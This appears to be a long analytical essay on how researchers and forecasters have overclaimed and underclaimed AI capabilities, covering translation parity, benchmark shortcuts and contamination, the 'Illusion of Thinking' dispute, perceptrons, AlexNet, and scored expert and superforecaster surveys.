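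Bowman thinks many researchers underclaim in reaction to hype. A reader of a draft of his paper replied that academics underclaim in every field, even those without hype, for ordinary career reasons. A paper that introduces a new method looks more important if the existing methods look bad. Some authors who cited Jia and Liang described the old failure and then announced a system that they said would fix it, which would be an odd way to fight hype. Other authors probably just copied an old description without checking it.

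A 2021 paper about Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgments, illustrates the incentive to compare a new model with a weak result from an older one. Its abstract reported accuracy of over 90% for Delphi and 52% for GPT-3, which was given no examples. With a better prompt and a few examples, GPT-3 scored about 84%, but the abstract did not mention this.

Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that evaluate language models and tested a related suspicion, that researchers choose weak models in order to report failures. If so, papers with negative conclusions should have tested models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did. They found no significant difference. This fits carelessness and cost better than a deliberate effort to counter hype, although it can't rule out that some authors chose weak models for that reason.

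Researchers also have career incentives to overclaim. *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient by the language researcher Benjamin Heinzerling, says that reviewers tended to accept papers with a record score and reject papers that only introduced a new test. He offers this as an anecdote, but such a preference would explain why researchers put more work into raising scores than into checking what the scores meant.

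### Human parity in translation

In March 2018 Microsoft said that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) asked bilingual crowd workers to rate single sentences from 0 to 100 for how accurately they conveyed the original. The paper defined *human parity* as no statistically significant difference between the ratings for the machine and for the human translators.

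Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing that there isn't one. If judges prefer the human translation 55% of the time, a test with 100 comparisons will miss that preference more than four times out of five. Hassan and colleagues did warn that parity did not mean the machine's translations were free of errors and might not extend to other languages or subjects, and they released their data so that others could check the claim.

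Two groups did so within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed the same translations to professional translators and asked which were more accurate.

| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |

The preference for the human translation was statistically significant only for whole articles. The machine translated each sentence separately, so it could be inconsistent in ways that nobody could see from one sentence alone. In a six-sentence article about an app, it called the app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout.

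*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) also found that half of the "Chinese" sentences had been written in English and translated into Chinese for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to use simpler language, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. The human translation was clearly better on sentences originally written in Chinese, while the machine ranked slightly higher, though not significantly, on those originally written in English. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine than bilingual researchers did.

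Whether a machine translation system has reached human parity also depends partly on which human translation it is compared with. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) counted errors in 150 sentences. The machine translation had at least one error in 118 of them, Microsoft's human translation in 81, and a second professional translation, edited to read smoothly, in 103. When translators compared the machine translation with this second human translation for accuracy, they had no significant preference.

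These re-tests used few judges and one pair of languages, but a much larger contest supports them. In 2018 a system for translating English into Czech outscored the human translation. In 2019 its organizers gave judges more context and used only original texts, and the human translation beat the same system.

Machine translation has since improved. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at contests in which annotators marked errors in both machine and human translations. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Some of the human translations were poor, so the 2024 results don't prove that machines beat the best translators. For Chinese to English, the pair Microsoft had chosen, the 2023 human translation ranked twelfth out of 16 and had errors in 87% of its segments. Still, citing the 2018 re-tests as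 evidence about today's systems repeats the mistake Bowman described.

### Shortcuts in the test data

A system can also score well by exploiting patterns in the test that have little to do with the skill being tested. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for such shortcuts in a task where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right without understanding either sentence, by answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In the standard training data, 2,158 examples supported that rule and only 261 contradicted it.

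The researchers wrote a new test, HANS, in which the rule and two narrower versions of it are often wrong. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT scored 84% on the standard test. On the HANS examples where these rules give the wrong answer, BERT and three other models mostly scored under 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got none of the examples right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

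A score far below chance is strong evidence of a shortcut, because guessing would be right half the time. It is weaker evidence about what BERT could learn. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. It sometimes handled kinds of sentences that they had left out of the added examples, but failed completely on others. They concluded that the training data had been a bigger problem than the design of the network.

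The Gradient describes a similar case, in which Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested whether BERT could choose which of two assumptions made an argument work. It scored 77%. They then showed BERT only the two assumptions, which made the task impossible to do by reasoning. It still scored 71%, because words such as "not" appeared more often in the right answers. After they balanced the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than chance, and they recommended discarding their own record score.

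Later models lost some of these weaknesses but not all. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that a version of DeBERTa scored 98% on the word-overlap part of HANS. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) reports that GPT-4 got over 90% of the misleading word-overlap examples right, but fewer than half of those in which the second sentence repeats a continuous stretch of the first, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

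### Test questions in the training data

Some of the web pages that language models learn from contain benchmark questions with their answers, so a model can score well by remembering them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) measured this effect by comparing models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, with their scores on new problems written in the same style. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the scores of models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions tended to drop more. The best models of the time did about as well on both sets, and even the worst affected could solve many of the new problems, so leaked questions had inflated some scores but could not explain most of the progress.

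Benchmark leakage may be a bigger problem now. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits of a programming agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it hadn't been told about. The agent's predecessor never did this. The paper also shows that some models, given a few questions from a benchmark, will write out other complete questions from it, with the answer options.

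The paper proposes an adjusted score that counts every leaked question as wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 14 of those 80 had leaked, its adjusted score is 66%. The true score probably lies between 66% and 80%, since the model might have solved some of the 14 anyway.

Replacing a leaked benchmark helps only for a while. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch from that popular set of programming tasks to SWE-Bench Pro because of growing contamination. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Models had become much better at programming, but the scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from that improvement.

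### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, the disk-moving puzzle that the General Problem Solver had tackled in the 1950s. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move, and a single illegal move meant failure.

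Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, success fell steeply at around eight disks and was close to zero by ten. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had a fundamental limit, and Gary Marcus, one of GPT-3's early critics, asked in a headline whether this was "a knockout blow" for language models.

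The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came from Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and listed the AI model Claude Opus as a coauthor. It made three objections:

- Long solutions run into the limit on how much a model can write, and some models had said that they were stopping to save space.
- One of the other puzzles, about ferrying people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Apple had counted the models' failures on these puzzles as errors.
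- When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one that worked.

The objection about the river puzzle was correct, and Apple's mistake was embarrassing. But the models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about length holds only for the largest towers. If a move takes ten tokens, Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, which is enough for 12 disks, and the models were failing at ten. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained errors, but by then many people had shared it as a refutation.

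A more mundane explanation, that a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long puzzle, accounts for more of the evidence. A model that makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time will solve 86% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of ten-disk puzzles. On a graph this looks like a collapse, although the model is equally accurate at every move. This would also explain why knowing the method did not help, since the models' difficulty was in carrying it out. It does not explain Apple's finding that models sometimes made their first mistake earlier in longer puzzles.

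Later experiments separated these possibilities. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the length problem by letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. The models still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. In September Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a complete plan and tested only whether they could follow it. Many models became less accurate once their own earlier mistakes were in the text, which could account for some of the early failures Apple saw. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

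That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. They used a small, older model, asked it for one move at a time, and took repeated votes on each move. They also gave it the strategy, so the result is evidence that a system of models can carry out a very long procedure reliably, but not that the model could have worked it out.

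Apple's measurements on the solvable puzzles were sound and showed a real weakness in the models of early 2025. But the paper's title, "The Illusion of Thinking", claimed much more than the measurements supported. Nobody would call a person's thinking an illusion because they lost track after several hundred moves.

### The perceptron controversy

A similar argument had begun with an overclaim in July 1958, when the US Navy presented the *perceptron*, a learning machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, to reporters in Washington. An IBM 704 simulating the machine learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 tries. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a computer that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

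A simple perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When the output is wrong, the learning rule adjusts the weights to move the total toward the correct side of the threshold. If any set of weights solves the problem, the rule will eventually find one that does.

For some problems, no such weights exist. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the machine should answer "yes" only when exactly one of them is 1. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* > *t*, because the machine must answer "yes" when only the first input is 1, and *b* > *t*, because it must do the same when only the second is 1. It must answer "no" when both are 0, so *t* is at least 0. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine will wrongly answer "yes" when both inputs are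 1.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They allowed the machine a layer of fixed detectors, each covering part of an image, before the weighted sum. The machine can determine whether an image has an odd number of black points only if at least one detector covers the entire image. It can't determine whether a figure is in one piece if each detector covers only a small area.

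Adding a layer of adjustable units lets a network solve the two-input problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and the output is "yes" when the first unit is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers might help, but wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Their theorems did not establish this, and they called it a question for research, but many readers remembered the judgment as part of the proof.

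The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues in a 1996 study that the 1969 book *Perceptrons* helped to close a dispute that was already going against the perceptron, and that people later gave it all the credit or blame for stopping neural-network research for more than a decade. From interviews with people on both sides, he found that neural-network researchers had known about the limits of single-layer machines for years, and that important groups had moved to other work before the book came out. The researchers were stuck because nobody had a good way to train several layers. Meanwhile, rival researchers who programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules were getting results and most of the government's money.

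Given the computers and training methods available in 1969, it was reasonable for researchers to leave neural networks, but they should not have concluded that adding layers would never let networks learn problems that a single layer could not. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error, and showed that networks with several layers could learn such problems.

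### Neural networks before and after AlexNet

In 2011, most computer-vision researchers still preferred other methods to neural networks. They hand-designed ways to describe the edges and textures in an image, then trained a fairly simple program to sort the descriptions. They had evidence for this preference, because large neural networks did poorly on the small collections of photographs that researchers usually used.

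ImageNet, a much larger collection, provided a better test. In its yearly contest, programs learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories and then made five guesses about each new picture. The best program missed the right category 28.2% of the time in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, missed it 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed descriptions.

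Earlier results had suggested that neural networks were improving. In August 2011 a Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber entered one in a contest to recognize German traffic signs. It misidentified 0.54% of the images, about half the human error rate. But traffic signs are simpler than ordinary photographs, so a skeptic could reasonably have waited for a harder test.

When Krizhevsky presented AlexNet's result at a workshop, Alexei Efros, a leading vision researcher, objected that ImageNet was too unlike the real world, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021). Other researchers tested whether the method worked elsewhere. By late 2013 Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley had used a similar network to locate objects in photographs, and beat the previous best score on a standard test by more than 30%. Most entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used neural networks. The field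 had accepted the result in about a year, faster than in the other cases here. The contest had fixed rules and hidden test answers, and AlexNet's winning margin was more than four times the previous year's improvement.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Researchers can also misjudge what their colleagues believe. In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing whether they agreed with a series of disputed statements, and what share of their colleagues would agree. The main results come from the 327 of 480 respondents who had published regularly in the field.

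One survey statement was that existing methods, given the computing power and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in language technology. Only 17% of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47% would. They also overestimated how many colleagues thought benchmarks were useful and underestimated how many thought linguistics would matter. About half agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some meaningful sense.

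Researchers who doubted that scale would be enough were in a large majority but thought the field was evenly split. Perhaps the enthusiasts published more striking results and got more attention. If so, a skeptic might have felt that the field needed correcting when most colleagues already agreed with them. The survey doesn't show that anyone wrote differently as a result, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer it.

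### Separating the causes

Publication delay is the best-measured of these distortions, but how much it contributes is uncertain. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap between the models tested in papers and the best available models widened by an average of about four points a year on a capability index, despite narrowing in 2024. On the day of publication, the median paper was 14.8 points behind. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so delay's share of that gap depends on an assumption. If the tests were run six months before publication, the median paper was 10.5 points behind at the time, and delay explains about 30% of the gap. If they were run a year before, delay explains about 74%. Delay also can't explain why at least 174 papers from 2025 tested nothing better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-3.

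Funding followed judgments about AI, as it did after the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, but there is less evidence that funding shaped those judgments. The clearest evidence comes from Papert, who wrote in 1988 that there had been some hostility behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky had been partly driven by seeing money and effort go into work they thought misguided. His admission covers only one side of one dispute, and it doesn't make the book's theorems any less correct.

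The effect of expertise tied to one method is harder to isolate, because specialists often have good reasons for their preferences. In 2012 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, withdrew a paper from the main computer vision conference and complained that the reviewers did not understand the approach, even though his network had matched or beaten the best results on standard tests. Another leading conference accepted the paper that year. One author's complaint about his reviewers is weak evidence of bias, but vision researchers changed their methods quickly after AlexNet, which suggests that habit had been part of the problem and that a clear enough result could overcome it.

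**Company publicity** mostly encourages overclaiming. Toral and colleagues list Microsoft's claim alongside Google's claim to be "bridging the gap" between human and machine translation and the translation company SDL's claim to have "cracked" Russian to English. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved open Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature. Such claims reach far more people than the corrections do. Still, outsiders could test Microsoft's claim so quickly because the company released its data.

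**Results held inside companies** have the opposite effect, since outsiders can't take account of a system they haven't seen. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Bill Gates, whose company Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, has said that in mid-2022 he challenged its researchers to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam. He expected this to take two or three years. That September they showed him GPT-4 answering 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. For the next six months, almost everyone else who wrote about the limits of language models was writing about weaker models.

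## How forecasts made in advance compare with what happened

Gates told his story about the biology exam after GPT-4 had passed it, so it depends on his memory of what he had expected, unlike a forecast written down beforehand. People remember their old expectations poorly. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various results from President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

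It must also be clear what would make a forecast right. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares two recent forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most mental work. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" but didn't define AGI, so it is unclear how to check the prediction. An expert panel surveyed that spring gave a median date of 2050 for AGI defined as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of nonphysical work, for at most five times what people cost.

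### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*,

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. (For questions with several options, people often add up the squared errors for all of them, so scores can exceed 1.)

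In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance that AI would reach the level it later reached on MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics contests. Experts gave it 21.4%. The superforecasters' Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.093 − 1)², or 0.82, and the experts' is 0.62. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have looked slightly better, with a score of 0.01 against the experts' 0.05. One question is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, and a useful comparison averages scores over many questions.

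Under this formula, forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

Many AI forecasts give a date, usually the year by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. If a group of these forecasts is well calibrated, about half of the events should happen before their forecast dates and half after.

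### The same survey, six years apart

In 2016 Katja Grace, a researcher who later led AI Impacts, asked authors at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. She got 352 responses. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The only miss outside the respondents' 90% range was the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still could not beat the best people. AI wrote a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year the respondents had expected.

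Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and got 738 responses, mostly from people who hadn't answered the earlier one. When Alexander graded their forecasts, nine milestones had already happened, all before the median forecast date and eight outside the 90% range.

The score of nine early and none late makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late in June 2023. The eight extreme misses are better evidence. If respondents gave each of the 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving that soon, about three should have done so. This comparison still needs some care because the misses were not independent. The judges credited a single product, ChatGPT, with five milestones. Alexander's grading is also rough. He counts two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video,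 as reached when grading the first survey but unreached when grading the second.

Respondents' median forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached were five, four, five, ten and nine years. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, so all five already met that definition when respondents answered.

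Respondents also put future dates on three milestones that AI had already reached. Besides poker, these were sorting images of unfamiliar objects into groups and writing simple Python programs. AI had done both in 2021, but respondents expected them in 2025. Respondents did little better at predicting the order of the milestones, with a correlation between expected and actual order of between 0.1 and 0.2.

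Some of these errors were unavoidable, since few of the respondents could have known about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. But they also missed results that had been public for a year or more.

### Two dates for one event

Respondents to both surveys answered two questions about when machines would be able to do everything people do. One was when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other was when they could do this for every occupation. The table shows the years by which respondents gave each an even chance of happening, including those from the 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

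| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. But the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations differ by 69 to 104 years, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about those jobs may make full automation seem further away. The question about tasks was also the only one that told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

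A smaller change in how the question was asked also had a large effect. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of success to reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while the others estimated the chance of success within 10, 20 or 50 years. For the question about every task, the first method produced a median of 17 years and the second 34.

Researchers with a settled view would not change their answers so easily. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive. Most of the others probably worked out their answers on the spot. Anyone who quotes "the experts' date" from these surveys should therefore say which question the researchers were asked.

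### Always a few years away

If people choose a date mainly because it sounds reasonable, it will tend to be the same number of years away whenever they are asked. Alexander cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years in the future. Suppose researchers think of a hard but possible task as six years away. In 2016 they will say 2022, and in 2022 they will say 2028. If AI first does the task in 2023, the 2016 forecasters will look much more skilled than the 2022 forecasters, although both reasoned the same way.

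Between 2016 and 2022, the median date respondents gave for the milestones moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if they had kept the milestones the same number of years away. A few dates moved much earlier. For example, respondents brought forward the date for matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, by 24 years.

The forecast dates moved both earlier and later from survey to survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences, who expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The 2023 respondents, surveyed after ChatGPT's release, gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 milestones, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*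 that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later, despite seven years of rapid progress.

### Grading the surveys again in 2026

Of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, 28 had median dates of 2026 or earlier, so about 14 should have happened by now. Alexander first listed 11 as achieved, and two more probably belong on the list. The 2024 contests in which no human translation ranked first suggest that machines can translate as well as an untrained bilingual person. Another milestone, in its full wording, requires a program that outscores professional game testers at Atari games, which DeepMind's Agent57 did on all 57 games of the standard test in 2020. That makes 13 out of 28, not counting arguable cases such as reading a text aloud like a voice actor.

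The 2016 forecasts still look good on average, but the average combines errors in opposite directions. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, milestones in language and programming came sooner than the respondents expected, while those in games and robotics came later. The longest-range forecasts were the least accurate. Respondents put the milestone for the Putnam math competition in 2051, but in November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90.

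The 2023 survey added several harder tasks. Most of its forecast dates are still in the future, so the comparison can only identify forecasts that were too late.

| Task, without further human help | Even odds by | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | 2028 | Coding agents could do it by 2025 |
| Fine-tune an open language model | 2028 | Coding agents could do it by 2025 |
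| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not reached |
| Research and write a paper fit for a leading machine-learning conference | 2042 | Disputed; an AI-written paper passed review at a less selective workshop in 2025 |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The last row relies on Williams's account of the proof. The result does not fully meet the survey's rules, which require AI to solve the problem without further human input, because Alpöge and Claude worked together. But respondents had expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem, and that order is now hard to defend.

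Survey respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027. If this doesn't happen, it will be little evidence against the forecast, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

Grace ran another survey in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described its results as "coming soon", and Grace advised treating all such forecasts as rough estimates. Experts also disagree a good deal, which a single median doesn't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts on the 2025 panel gave 81% or more, and another quarter 30% or less, on the question about a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

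### Forecasters with a track record

Most AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, so skilled forecasters might have done better. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted what the best scores on two benchmarks would be in June 2022.

| Benchmark | Score when introduced | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
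| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

On MATH, the forecasters expected scores to rise by 6 points, but they rose by 43. The forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt's forecast was lower than theirs, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had said that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that large gains would need better algorithms. In a sense this was right, because the model that scored 50%, Minerva, was not just a larger model. It was a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, and it wrote out its steps and took the most common answer from many attempts. With one attempt per problem, it scored about 34%. In mid-2021, most researchers had not yet heard of having models write out their steps, which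 probably made the forecasts worse.

Steinhardt made new forecasts in 2022. A year later, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Either he had learned from the first miss or the trend had become easier to see.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the superforecasters and the experts had each assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

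| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.82 and the experts' was 0.58 when the four questions are scored as yes-or-no. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Four questions on related subjects are a small sample, but both groups erred in the same direction on all of them.

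The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so their underestimates of AI progress did not simply reflect pessimism about technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend formula. Most of the questions were not about AI, and the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that, unlike scores on MATH, change slowly.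 The results therefore don't prove that extending a trend is the best way to forecast AI, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

The forecasts of spending were also too low. Both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million. A reader of Planned Obsolescence who looked through the full tournament report found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, which made their forecasts worse.

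Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts and gives more weight to users with good records, has also had trouble forecasting AI. Its estimated arrival date for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose again, then dropped sharply around April 2022, when Google published its PaLM paper, although PaLM mostly confirmed a trend that forecasters already knew about. On 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, Metaculus beat a simple statistical rule, but by less than on its questions in general. Alexander cautions that the AI questions may just have been harder.

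### A group that expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025 that came out quite differently. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

| Measure | Latest value shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
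|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
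| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exact. This may be partly luck, since the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and the newest models had not been tested. On FrontierMath, respondents who answered before OpenAI announced o3 saw a best score of only 2%.

On Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents wrote that the tasks looked very hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Forecasting a published score also involves predicting what a company will choose to publish, and other respondents thought companies would withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny.

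The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August, and by the end of 2024 the true rate was about $6.4 billion. The old figure explains only a small part of the error, though. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make weapons such as pathogens. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. Most respondents had not expected models to give much help to people with only basic training in biology.

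The AI Digest recruited these participants mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical researchers. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, 17 years before the median date in Grace's 2023 survey, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. People who follow AI this closely know the latest benchmark scores and have seen several rise quickly.

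According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, accurate benchmark forecasts would naively put the world on course for the 2030 date. That inference is weak because respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did just as well on the questions about 2025 as those who expected them sooner, so a year of results could not distinguish the two views.

### Who was too slow, and about what

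A short horizon alone can't explain why the 2025 survey did better, because Steinhardt's contest also asked for forecasts about one year ahead, and its forecast for MATH was off by 37 points. The two groups of forecasters were different and had different evidence. In 2021, MATH was a few months old, so there was hardly any trend to extend. By the end of 2024, people who followed the field had seen scores on several benchmarks rise from very low to high within a couple of years.

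Expertise seems to have helped people forecast AI progress, though experts still underestimated it. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the AI results that occurred more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds a similar order in forecasts from the following years. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that reading a company head's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd includes his own forecasts from March 2025, which critics had called hype but turned out too slow. He had argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in this conclusion.

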